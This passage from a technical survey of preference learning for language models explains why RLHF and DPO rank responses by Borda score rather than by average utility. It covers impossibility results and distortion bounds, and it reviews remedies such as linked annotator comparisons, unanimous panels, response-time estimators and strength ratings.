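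To see how common the problem might be, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and grouped respondents by political leaning. They estimated each group's utilities from the share of the group that picked each answer, assuming that the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its utility. They then calculated Borda rankings with all the answers sampled equally, and searched for the smallest change in sampling that would alter the ranking.

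The ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer changed for 136. In half of the cases where a change was possible, moving less than 23% of the draws from some answers to others was enough (a total variation distance below 0.23). With four answers at 25% each, a shift of about that size means almost eliminating one answer and nearly doubling another, though Shirali and colleagues call it modest. But equal sampling is itself unrealistic for language models. As Halpern and colleagues note, a model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which can appear in many paraphrases, so the shares in a real dataset may be very uneven.

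One of the questions, answered by 5,101 people, was how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, Borda ranked the third of the four answers first, even though it was only the second or third choice of each political group. The average favoured the fourth, "not at all likely". Changing the sampling by 0.2 was enough to change Borda's top answer. Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and report that the Borda and average rankings agreed on most questions, perhaps because the groups often answered alike. The study also treats everyone with the same political leaning as having the same utilities. A person's answer about their next car is not a preference over responses that a model will give to everybody, so the 20% is weak evidence of how often reward models are sensitive to sampling.

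### How middling responses win

The electric vehicle question also shows that a response that is nobody's favourite can come first. In a simpler example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of people judge summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the other two at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, while medium has 1. Yet medium has the highest Borda score, because against either rival, two of the three types are likely to choose it.

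Medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each rival, so the fitted reward would put it about 0.01 ahead, which makes little difference to a policy unless λ is very small. In a larger simulation, Shirali and colleagues placed 40 possible responses around a circle, with three types whose favourites were ten steps apart. The policy that was best for average utility favoured responses near the two outer types' favourites, while DPO favoured responses near the middle type's favourite.

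### When the Borda and average rankings agree

If everyone has the same utilities, the two rankings coincide, because a person's chance of choosing a response rises with its utility whatever the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, training also recovers the order of the average utilities for one kind of disagreement. In this kind, the differences between a random person's utility for each response and the average utility for that response are independent across responses and all have the same distribution.

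That condition fits random errors of judgment better than differences in taste. In the running example, everyone agrees about b but not about a or c, so the distributions differ. They also aren't independent, because anyone who likes a more than average likes c less. Real disagreements are probably similar, in that some responses are more divisive than others and a person's opinion of one often predicts their opinion of another.

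Small utility gaps help too. Near zero the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(βt) ≈ ½ + βt/4, and substituting this into the Borda score gives

B(y) − B(y′) ≈ (β/4) × (average utility of y − average utility of y′),

whatever the sampling distribution. Less precise annotators can therefore produce a better ranking. If choice precision in the running example fell from 1 to 0.1, the Borda scores would be 0.508 for c, 0.502 for a and 0.490 for b, which is the order of the averages. Shirali and colleagues found the same effect in their example with y₁ and y₂. With equal sampling, halving β moved y₂, which has the higher average, from second place to first. The price is that the gaps between scores become tiny, so the developer needs many more comparisons to detect them.

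Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking responses by Borda score can give a different order from ranking them by average utility, even when most people prefer the response with the higher average in every pair. For instance, suppose 60% of people value responses a, b and c at 3, 1 and 0, the other 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5, and everyone always chooses the response they value more. The averages are 1.8, 1 and 0.2, and a majority agrees with this order in each of the three pairs. But b has a higher Borda score than a, 0.7 compared with 0.6, because everyone prefers b to c.

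With language models, other errors can matter more than the choice between Borda and the average. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a dataset of chatbot conversations as if the labels came from three types of people, who prefer long, short and medium-length texts respectively, and trained Llama-3-8B on the anonymous labels. The reward model agreed with the average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, while DPO agreed on only 67.4%. In theory both should produce the same Borda ranking, so most of DPO's extra errors must come from something else, such as imperfect training or generalisation.

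### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues did not claim to recover the average, and they proved that no method can do so in general from comparisons of this kind. They proposed instead that a reward model should signal when a single number is hiding disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a probability distribution over utilities. In one version this is a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and training maximises the likelihood that a draw from the chosen response's distribution exceeds a draw from the rejected one's:

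Φ((mean of chosen − mean of rejected) / √(variance of chosen + variance of rejected)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Half of its annotators' choices reflect which response was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful, and the researchers hid this label from the model. They measured the hidden disagreement with r², the share of the variation in utility that the responses account for. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value on the combined data indicated that the model was missing information, but did not identify what was missing.

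The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The helpfulness figures show how often each model agreed with annotators on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
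|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced version, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced version, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious variants score each response by the 1% quantile of its utility distribution, so a response gets a low score if it might have a very low utility. All of the improvement came from this step, since scoring by the mean alone did worse than standard training. The cautious score resembles the robust aggregate, and it would choose b if applied to the true utilities in the running example. The experiment tested only how reward models score given answers, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on those scores.

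The method also relies heavily on its assumptions. It treats the utilities of the two responses in a comparison as independent draws, although one person judges both. The running example breaks this assumption, because the people who love c are the ones who dislike a. The win rates in the example also do not determine the variances, because three normal distributions have six parameters, or four once we fix the zero and the scale of utility, while three responses provide only three win rates. A large language model can share information across many responses and prompts, but the variance it learns then depends on how it generalises.

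Later work has largely moved from a distribution for each response to several complete reward functions. As Halpern and colleagues describe, some methods sort annotators into groups and train a reward model for each, and others place each person's reward function in a shared low-dimensional space so that a few choices are enough to estimate it. A 2025 method by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices reproduce the population's win rates, without grouping people. Each function scores every response, so the set can represent a tendency for people who like response a to dislike response c.

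## Can the average utility be recovered from anonymous choices?

No method can recover the average utility from anonymous comparisons in general, because populations with different average utilities can produce identical data. This applies to standard training, which ranks responses by Borda score, and to any other way of analysing the same comparisons.

### Two populations, one dataset

Take two responses, A and B, and set β to 1. In population P, 75% of people favour A by 0.619 and 25% favour B by 2.944. Members of the majority pick A 65% of the time and members of the minority pick it 5% of the time, so A's share of the choices is

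0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.50.

A's average utility minus B's is

0.75 × 0.619 − 0.25 × 2.944 ≈ −0.27,

which means that B is better on average. Population Q is the mirror image, with 75% favouring B by 0.619 and 25% favouring A by 2.944. A again receives half the choices, but its average is now 0.27 higher than B's.

If each person makes one comparison and the developer keeps no record of who made it, the choices from both populations are distributed like fair coin tosses. A method that ranks B first when the data come from P will also rank B first when they come from Q, where that is wrong. A method that guesses will be right half the time. More comparisons don't help. Even a developer who knew how common each type was, and how strongly its members felt, could not tell which option each type preferred.

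The curvature of the logistic function causes the problem. Let Δ be a random person's utility gap between A and B, and Δ̄ its average. Shirali and colleagues approximate A's share of the choices by

σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄)·Var(Δ).

The share is one number, but it depends on both the average gap and how much people's gaps vary. In population P, the average gap alone would give A 43.2% of the choices. The variance term raises this to 47.2%, and the terms the approximation omits account for the remaining difference from the actual share.

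A developer who knew the variance could correct for most of the error, but Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance from anonymous data. An M-estimator is any method that minimises a sum of losses with one term per comparison, as nearly all reward-model training does.

### The general theorem and its assumptions

Three papers have proved versions of this result under different assumptions. In the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, people choose without noise, and the algorithm receives unlimited comparisons of every pair and always gives the same output for the same data. For any such algorithm, there is a population for which the learned utilities put the options in a different order from the average utilities. This is perhaps unsurprising, because noiseless choices contain no information about how strongly people feel.

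Noisy choices contain some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, because people make more mistakes when they care less. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that this information is not enough to recover the average utility, even when there are only two annotators, both follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the algorithm is given the exact win rates. For any algorithm, there are utilities for which its rewards are arbitrarily far from the mean of the two annotators' utilities, even after adding the best-fitting constant.

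Suppose two types of people are equally common and A beats B two-thirds of the time overall. If both types pick A two-thirds of the time, the average utility gap between A and B is 0.69. If one type picks A 99.9% of the time and the other 33.4%, the overall win rate is the same but the average gap is 3.1. This gap grows without limit as the first type's rate approaches 100%.

With two equally common types, the win rate shows which response has the higher average utility, but not the size of the gap. A can win more than half of its comparisons only if its supporters prefer it more strongly than any opponents prefer the other response, so A must also have the higher average. The win rate can favour the wrong response only if the types differ in size, as in populations P and Q, or if there are more than two types.

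Shirali and colleagues prove the most general version, which concerns the order of the average utilities. If there are at least two responses and at least two types of people, and choice probabilities change continuously with the utility gap, no algorithm can learn this order without information about the annotators. Learning the order here only means beating a random ordering by some fixed margin, using a number of comparisons that may depend on the average utilities but not on how people differ around them.

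One of their proofs works as follows:

1. Start with any population. Shrink it to a fraction 1/γ of its size, fill the remaining places with people who are indifferent between all responses, and multiply the original members' utilities by γ. The averages stay the same.
2. Let γ grow. More and more of the comparisons come from indifferent people, and a dataset of any fixed size comes to look like coin tosses.
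3. An algorithm that beat chance would therefore have to find the right order in coin tosses. But the starting population could have had any order, so the algorithm cannot favour all of them at once.

This proof uses people with arbitrarily strong feelings and a fixed number of comparisons, so for any given γ, a large enough sample might still reveal the order. The example of populations P and Q needs neither assumption, since nobody's gap exceeds 2.944 and the data remain identical however many comparisons there are. But it covers only a single pair under the Bradley–Terry model.

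The continuity condition excludes people who always choose the better response, however small the gap, but Siththaranjan and colleagues had already covered that case. The anonymity condition matters most in practice. None of these theorems applies when a developer can link comparisons made by the same person. Procaccia and colleagues note that their result does not contradict earlier proofs that data on enough responses can identify certain mixtures of types.

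### How far the average can be bounded

The win rate still limits how large the average gap in utility can be if there is a limit to how strongly anyone can feel. Suppose A gets half the choices and nobody's gap exceeds 3. The average favours A most when 38% of people favour A by 3 and the other 62% favour B by 1.26, which puts A ahead by 0.36 on average. By symmetry, B could be ahead by the same amount.

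In general, let M be the largest possible gap and s be A's share of the choices. The highest average gap that fits the data is

M − (σ(M) − s)/σ′(t), where t solves σ(M) − σ(t) = σ′(t)·(M − t),

provided s lies between σ(t) and σ(M). Here −t is how much the mild opponents favour B. Swapping A and B gives the lowest average. The table applies this formula to three limits.

| Largest gap anyone can have | Possible average gaps if A gets 50% | Share above which A must have the higher average |
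|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.36 to 0.36 | 56.3% |
| 5 | −1.06 to 1.06 | 63.3% |
| 10 | −3.24 to 3.24 | 73.9% |
| No limit | Any value | No share below 100% is enough |

In the running example, a beats c in 57.4% of comparisons and nobody's utility gap between them exceeds 5. The average gap could then be anywhere from −0.47 to 1.65. This interval contains the true value, −0.2, but it includes both positive and negative values, so it doesn't show which response is better on average. Win rates for other pairs could narrow the interval, because the same population produced all of them.

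Choosing the limit means assuming how often people mistakenly pick the response they like less. With a gap of 3, they do so about once in 21 comparisons, and with a gap of 10, about once in 22,000. A developer who thinks that gaps of 10 exist but are rare has to accept the wide interval, unless they also specify how rare those gaps are.

Economists have had a similar problem with shopping data. Hausman and Newey (2016), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Average Welfare*, study data that record each person's purchases at only one price and one income. These data show how demand is distributed at each price and income, but not how any one person would respond if either changed. So in general they don't identify the average consumer surplus, a money measure of what consumers gain from being able to buy at a given price. Hausman and Newey instead derive bounds on this average by limiting how much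 a person's purchases can change with income, much as M limits utility gaps.

When Hausman and Newey applied their method to petrol demand, the bounds on average surplus were tight, but those on average deadweight loss, the harm a tax does beyond the revenue it raises, were wider. So an average that can't be identified can sometimes be bounded tightly enough to use. This gives little reason to expect tight bounds for reward models, though, because consumer surplus is measured in money and economists have prices to work with, while comparisons of chatbot responses have no such common unit.

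### Distortion

Bounds on one pair do not tell a developer how much average utility a whole training method could lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio from voting theory. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and define a method's distortion as

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility that the method achieves),

in the worst case over all populations, as the number of comparisons grows without limit. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst population, the method achieves half the average utility that was possible. On this scale, β is the gap between the best and worst possible responses in units of choice noise, so it plays the role of the limit M above.

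Earlier work on distortion assumed that voters rank candidates without error. Gölz and colleagues recount that, under this assumption, the distortion of every rule grows with the number of candidates, and Borda's is infinite. Noisy choices allow a bound that doesn't depend on the number of responses, because the rate of mistakes is evidence of how much people care. If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with its utility advantage, average utility gaps could be recovered exactly from win rates. The loss comes from the logistic curve's departure from a straight line.

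The proof makes this precise by enclosing the curve between straight lines. For positive gaps, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope ¼. It also lies above the line that joins its midpoint to its value at the largest gap, which has slope

ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

For negative gaps the two lines swap places. Write U(x) for the average utility of response x, and p(x, y) for the share of choices between x and y that go to x. Because linear inequalities survive averaging over people, it follows that

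p(x, y) − ½ ≤ β·(¼·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)).

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left-hand side is not negative, and so

U(y)/U(x) ≤ ¼/ℓ = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

A response that at least ties with the best one is therefore worse by at most this factor. The factor is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10, and for large β it is close to β/2. It approaches 1 as β falls because the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range when people's choices are imprecise.

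Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor when each person makes one comparison and there are many responses. Their proof uses a population that splits evenly on every pair of responses. With β = 5, for example, suppose 2.47% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.53% value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every win rate is 50%. But the special response has an average utility of 0.0247 and every other has 0.00975, a ratio of 2.53. Because the comparisons don't reveal which response is special, a method can find it only by chance, which is unlikely when there are many responses.

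If each person makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns within each person's answers, so this proof no longer covers every method. It still covers all methods, including the standard ones, that give little probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote.

### Bounds for RLHF, DPO and NLHF

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the optimal factor. It uses no reward model and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average when a random person compares their responses. Such a policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the inequality above applies with policies in place of single responses.

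RLHF lacks this property. Without a KL limit, it puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. That response does well on average against the sampled alternatives, but it may not do well in a direct comparison with the best response. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to apply the linear bounds twice, first to compare the Borda winner with the average sampled response and then to compare that average with the best response. The resulting upper bound on distortion is the square of the optimal factor. They also prove that RLHF's distortion always exceeds the optimal factor when there are at least three responses, and that for large β it is at least about β, twice the optimum. In their analysis, DPO is equivalent to RLHF, so it has the same distortion.

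The table gives the bounds at β = 10 where the formulas yield a number.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit | Correlated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Above 5.00, at most 25.0 | Can grow exponentially with β | No finite bound |
| NLHF | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Any method, one comparison per person, many responses | At least 5.00 | At least 5.00 | At least 5.00 |

A KL limit caps how far a policy may move from π₀, and Gölz and colleagues compare the policy with the best one within that limit. The limit can hurt RLHF badly because it may rule out the response that the reward model gets right and leave a choice between two that it gets wrong.

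The construction has three responses, a, b and c. In a version with β = 10, one person in 4,000 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The developer samples c about 22,000 times as often as a or b, so a and b are rarely compared with each other, and their rewards depend on how often each is chosen over c. People choose b over c 0.030% of the time, because of the few who value b highly, and a over c only 0.025% of the time. The reward model therefore ranks b above a.

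Now suppose that π₀ writes a and b about equally often and almost never writes c. With a suitable KL limit, the policy can shift freely between a and b but can't move much probability to c. RLHF then produces a policy that writes b nearly all the time, for an average utility of about 0.00025. Writing a would have given 0.1, so the ratio is 400, compared with NLHF's guarantee of 5.00. NLHF avoids this mistake because it uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 73% of the time.

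This example depends on a huge mismatch between the responses being compared and those that π₀ writes, which a developer would avoid by drawing the comparisons from π₀ itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case, and their only lower bound there is the milder one from the setting without a KL limit. Their bound for NLHF also holds with the usual KL penalty. The resulting policy achieves at least the guaranteed fraction of the average utility that any policy could achieve without moving further from π₀.

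The last column of the table concerns how the developer forms pairs. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit assumes that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently. If some pairs appear much more often than they would under independent sampling, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any β, while NLHF's guarantee still holds.

Gölz and colleagues apply this to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Chatbot Arena also fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. The top model could therefore give users much less average utility than another model on the list. This is a reason to check the leaderboard with a different rule, but it isn't evidence that the current leader is a poor choice, because the theorem shows only that some populations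 and sampling schemes would produce such an error.

### Worst cases and ordinary datasets

An upper bound on distortion applies to every population that meets its assumptions, so a developer can rely on it without knowing how people disagree. To choose a plausible β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that 1% of the time, people pick the worst possible response over the best. This gives β ≈ 4.60 and a distortion bound of about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. NLHF would then achieve at least 43% of the best average utility. If people made this mistake 10% of the time, β would be 2.2 and the guarantee would rise to 73%.

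The bound does not predict how much a method loses on ordinary data, and a method with a better worst-case guarantee may do no better on a particular dataset. Dividing the utilities in the running example by 5 puts them between 0 and 1, with β = 5. Without a KL limit, RLHF chooses a, whose average is 1.8 on the original scale, although c has an average of 2.0. The ratio is 1.11, far below both the optimal factor of 2.53 and RLHF's upper bound of 6.4. NLHF would also choose a, because a beats each of the other responses by majority vote. In the earlier example with long, medium and short summaries, both methods choose the medium one and the ratio is 1.33.

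The populations that produce the worst ratios can also be odd. In the example with the special response, nearly everyone is nearly indifferent, and even the best response has an average utility of only 0.0247. Choosing the wrong one lowers average utility by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that 42% of people value the special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 58% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.35. Choices between any two responses still split about evenly at β = 5. The ratio falls to about 2.07, but the loss rises to about 0.22. A developer who cares about how much utility people lose should worry more about this population, even though its distortion is smaller.

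The ratio also depends on where zero lies. If everyone in the running example valued every response 5 points more, their choices and the loss of 0.2 would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from 1.11 to 7.0/6.8 ≈ 1.03. The guarantee would meanwhile get worse, because utilities would reach 10 and fitting them between 0 and 1 would require β = 10. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same β and the same scale, which is a substantial assumption about how people's utilities compare.

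Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time with a fixed list of responses. With finite data, their guarantees include an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people and grows when some responses rarely appear in the comparisons. In a real dataset, most responses appear only once or twice, so a reward model has to generalise from similar text, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that generalisation. A developer also can't calculate the ratio for their own dataset from anonymous choices, because it depends on the average utility, which can't be recovered from those choices.

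Distortion also does not measure how the loss is distributed among people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) contrasts this aggregate measure with its own study of how the loss arises between participants or groups. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF's guarantee for the whole population does not extend to subgroups. In the running example, both methods come within 10% of the best possible average but give the minority a response it values at zero.

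## What further data or assumptions make the average identifiable?

Anonymous comparisons can't identify the average utility in general, because a single choice contains too little information about how strongly the person feels. A developer can identify it by collecting data that reflects strength of feeling, or by assuming enough about the population that choices alone suffice.

Let Δ be one person's utility gap between responses A and B. If a developer could give each annotation a score whose expected value is that person's Δ, the mean score would converge to the average gap, however people differ. But when each annotation is a single choice, the developer can only assign one score to A and another to B, so the expected score is a constant plus a multiple of σ(Δ). That curve flattens as Δ grows, so the expected score can't equal Δ for everyone.

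The same problem affects any form with a fixed list of possible answers, because the expected score stays within the range of the listed scores, while a utility gap can be any size. If no exact score exists for such a form, there are always two populations that give the same data but have different averages.

### Several comparisons from the same person

Suppose the developer knows which comparisons came from the same annotator, though not who the annotator is. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of linked comparisons to improve DPO. Let p be a person's probability of choosing A over B. The share of people who would choose A twice is E[p²] and A's win rate is E[p], so the two together give

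Var(p) = E[p²] − E[p]².

Near the average gap Δ̄, a small change in Δ changes p by σ′(Δ̄) times as much. This gives the approximation

Var(Δ) ≈ Var(p)/σ′(Δ̄)²,

which supplies the term that was missing from the earlier approximation:

A's share ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄)·Var(Δ).

Standard DPO in effect keeps only σ(Δ̄). First-order corrected DPO keeps both terms. It writes Δ̄ as the difference in λ·log(π/π₀) between the two responses and fits the policy to the choices as before.

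Shirali and colleagues train a separate model to predict the chance that one person makes two given choices, possibly on different prompts. They then apply it with the same pair of responses for both choices, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The correction therefore depends on how well that model generalises.

They tested the method in their simulation with 40 responses around a circle, where ordinary DPO favours the middle type's favourite. The corrected policy favoured the outer types' favourites, as the average requires. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends worked even better. One likely reason is that the formula underestimates the variance when some people feel strongly. In population P from the previous section, where 75% favour A by 0.619 and 25% favour B by 2.944, the formula gives a variance of 1.12, but the true variance is 2.38.

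The correction can also get the size of a gap badly wrong. In the running example, the corrected formula matches the win rate between a and c only if c is ahead by 1.28. This puts the two in the right order, but the true gap is 0.2.

Two linked answers from each person still can't distinguish population P from its mirror image Q, because in both, 31.75% of people would choose A twice, 31.75% would choose B twice, and the rest would choose each once. A third answer does distinguish them, because 20.6% of people would choose A all three times in P and 24.7% would in Q. More generally, if there are at most K types of people, 2K − 1 independent answers from each person about the same pair determine each type's share and utility gap, and therefore the average.

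If the number of types is unknown, extra answers per person only narrow the range of possible averages. Suppose nobody's gap exceeds 3. With one answer per person, the average gap can be uncertain by up to 0.36 in either direction. A second answer doesn't improve this worst case, but a third reduces it to about 0.09. Three answers per person are therefore much more useful than two for estimating the average.

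### A panel with every type

If the developer can recognise each annotator's type, every pair can go to a panel with one member of each type. Shirali and colleagues show that the panels that agree unanimously then reveal the average exactly. Suppose there are K equally common types with gaps Δ₁, …, Δ_K. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one person's odds of choosing A over B are exp(Δ). The odds of a unanimous choice of A over a unanimous choice of B are the product of the members' odds,

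exp(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K) = exp(K·Δ̄).

Among unanimous panels, the share that prefers A is therefore σ(K·Δ̄). If the developer keeps only these panels, multiplies the reward gap in DPO's loss by K and trains as usual, the policy converges to the one best for average utility. A panel of K random people wouldn't work, because their agreement depends only on the overall win rate.

This loss discards every panel whose members disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, so does every consistent loss that fits the policy directly and depends on the responses only through π and π₀. The formula above suggests why. Going from unanimity for B to unanimity for A changes every member's choice, so the odds between those outcomes depend on the sum of the gaps, whereas the odds between any other two outcomes depend on how the types differ.

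Unanimity can be rare. In the running example, a panel that reflects the population has three members of the majority and two of the minority, and they would all agree on a or c only about once in 6,900 attempts. It would take more than half a million individual choices to establish from unanimous panels, at two standard errors, that c has the higher average.

If the developer instead estimated each group's utility gap from its own win rate and averaged the two estimates, about 3,200 choices from each group would give the same precision, so the labels themselves are not the problem. Shirali and colleagues similarly recommend training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' rewards, and using the result to relabel the data for DPO.

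They tested the unanimous-panel loss on HH-RLHF, with the same three simulated types as before. The figures measure agreement with the true average utility on test pairs, and the first row repeats the earlier results for anonymous labels.

| Training data | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One choice per pair, from a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| A choice on which all three types agree | 93.9% | 71.7% |

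The gain of 4.3 points amounts to 368 more correct test pairs for each method. But the researchers redrew the three types' simulated choices until they agreed, so every pair produced a usable label. Real annotators could not be asked repeatedly until they agreed by chance, so most panels would have to be discarded, and the test does not account for that loss of data. Even with these labels, DPO did much worse than an ordinary reward model trained on anonymous choices.

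### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* therefore uses response times to recover the average from anonymous annotators who each make a single choice. The method relies on the drift-diffusion model, which is a standard way to model quick decisions in psychology and neuroscience.

In this model, a person's leaning starts at zero and moves randomly as they consider the two responses. It also drifts towards the response they value more, at a rate equal to their utility gap v. They choose A when their leaning reaches +d and B when it reaches −d. The boundary d represents caution, since a higher boundary means slower decisions and fewer mistakes. The probability of choosing A works out as

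σ(2dv),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2d. The average decision time is (d/v)·tanh(dv), so it falls as the gap grows.

Populations P and Q both have a win rate of 50%, but their decision times differ. With d = ½, so that β = 1, choices of B in population P take 0.200 units of time on average and choices of A take 0.240, because the minority who strongly favour B decide quickly. In population Q the times are reversed. In both populations, the response that is chosen more quickly on average has the higher average utility.

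To turn this into an estimate, the paper scores each annotation +w(t) if the person chose A after time t and −w(t) if they chose B. With c_k = (2k + 1)d, the weight is

w(t) = Σ_k (c_k²/t − 1)·exp(−c_k²/(2t)) / Σ_k (−1)^k·c_k·exp(−c_k²/(2t)),

where both sums start at k = 0. The expected score is exactly v for every v, and the paper proves that no other smooth weight has this property. Because a response time can take infinitely many values, the limit on forms with a fixed list of answers doesn't apply. If d = 1, an indifferent person takes one unit of time on average. A choice made in 0.2 units then has a weight of 4.0, compared with 1.0 at 0.5 units, 0.16 at 1 unit and 0.004 at 2 units.

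The developer doesn't know d, but can estimate it from the fastest responses. Let L(ρ) be the average of exp(−ρT) over all response times T. When ρ is large, slow responses contribute almost nothing to this average, and −log L(ρ)/√(2ρ) approaches d. The paper uses a refined version,

(log L(ρ) − log L(4ρ))/√(2ρ),

which cancels the largest source of bias. The method lets ρ grow slowly with the number of responses. If people's utility gaps are bounded and everyone has the same boundary, the estimated average converges to the true one. A developer who then picks the response with the highest estimated average achieves a distortion of 1 in the limit.

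In simulations with several preference distributions, the estimator's error kept falling as the sample grew, while a standard Bradley–Terry fit kept a bias that more data did not remove. Using the estimated boundary instead of the true one made the results only moderately worse.

The paper also used data from a 2019 experiment in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of the participants' individually estimated weights on money and delay. From 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the standard fit. This is an angular error of about 3.6° instead of 6.5°. The improvement is small, and choices about delayed money involve much less reading than choices between chatbot responses.

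Reading time is probably the biggest obstacle for language models, because response times include the time the annotator spends reading. If reading adds the same delay to every response time, the original boundary estimate grows without limit as the sample grows. The paper derives a version that estimates and removes a fixed delay, but it leaves random or varying delays for future work. For long responses, it suggests adding a feature to the utility gap that captures how hard they are to compare. This may not be enough, because extra reading slows a decision whichever response the person chooses, whereas a term in the utility gap pushes the choice toward one response.

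Differences in caution are also a problem, because the boundary estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the population. If some people's boundary is twice the lowest, then when their preferences are weak, their scores average only about a ninth of their true utility gap, so the method gives those preferences very little weight. The paper suggests estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as each type of task or annotation interface, but this helps only if caution is similar within a group.

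Accidental clicks could also distort the estimates. With d = 1, a click after 0.01 units of time has a weight of 99, although under the model real decisions almost never happen so fast. A developer would need to remove such clicks before estimating either the boundary or the average.

Recording times takes little effort and doesn't require tracking annotators. But according to the paper, standard alignment datasets don't include times, so developers can't apply the method to the comparisons they already have.

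### Ratings and strength labels

A more direct approach is to ask people how much they like each response. If a person's rating equals their utility plus random error, the expected difference between their ratings of A and B equals the difference in their utilities, so the developer only has to average the rating differences across people.

Real people use rating scales differently. One person might give most responses between 60 and 80 out of 100, while another uses the whole range. A simple model of this is

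rating = aᵢ + sᵢ·uᵢ(y) + error,

where aᵢ is how generous person i is and sᵢ is how far they stretch the scale. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from another removes aᵢ but leaves sᵢ. The average rating difference then estimates E[sᵢΔᵢ], which gives more influence to people who stretch the scale. In the running example, c is ahead of a by only 0.2 on average. If the majority stretched the scale just over 11% more than the minority, a would come out ahead.

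Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. The majority would then rate a, b and c at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the minority would rate them at 0, 0.3 and 1. Response a would have the highest average, at 0.6, but that result depends on the assumption that everyone's best and worst responses are equally far apart in utility. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help either, because it reduces random error but not differences in how people use the scale.

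*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adapts DPO to use ratings, even when some are missing, and tests the method with noisy ratings. Other developers collect labels for how much better the chosen response is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two ways of using these strength labels, both studied in the HelpSteer2-Preference project. One requires a larger reward gap when the stated preference is stronger, and the other gives stronger preferences more weight in the loss.

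If the weights in the running example were proportional to people's true utility gaps, a would receive 45.5% of the weighted votes against c, instead of 57.4% of the unweighted ones, and the result would match the order of the averages. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" are much coarser than these weights, but they can still help a lot. Suppose nobody's gap exceeds 5. With plain choices, the average gap can be uncertain by up to 1.06 in either direction. If the form instead has four answers ("much better" and "slightly better" for each response), and people say "much better" when their gap plus the usual logistic noise exceeds 3, the uncertainty falls to about 0.16.

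This improvement requires everyone to mean the same thing by "much better". If the minority in the example reserved the phrase for extreme cases, they would seem to care less than they do. Ratings and strength labels are easy to collect and are probably the most practical evidence of intensity today, but they identify the average only if the developer is willing to compare one person's words or numbers with another's.

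### Near-ties between similar responses

Some assumptions about utility make the average identifiable from ordinary anonymous comparisons. Suppose each response has known features, such as its length or level of detail, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of them. The weights θ differ from person to person. If two responses differ by δ in a single feature, A's share of the choices is E[σ(θδ)], which for small δ is

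½ + E[θ]·δ/4 − E[θ³]·δ³/48 + …

The slope at δ = 0 is E[θ]/4. A developer can therefore recover the average weight, and with it the average utility of every response, by comparing very similar responses and measuring how quickly the win rate moves away from 50%.

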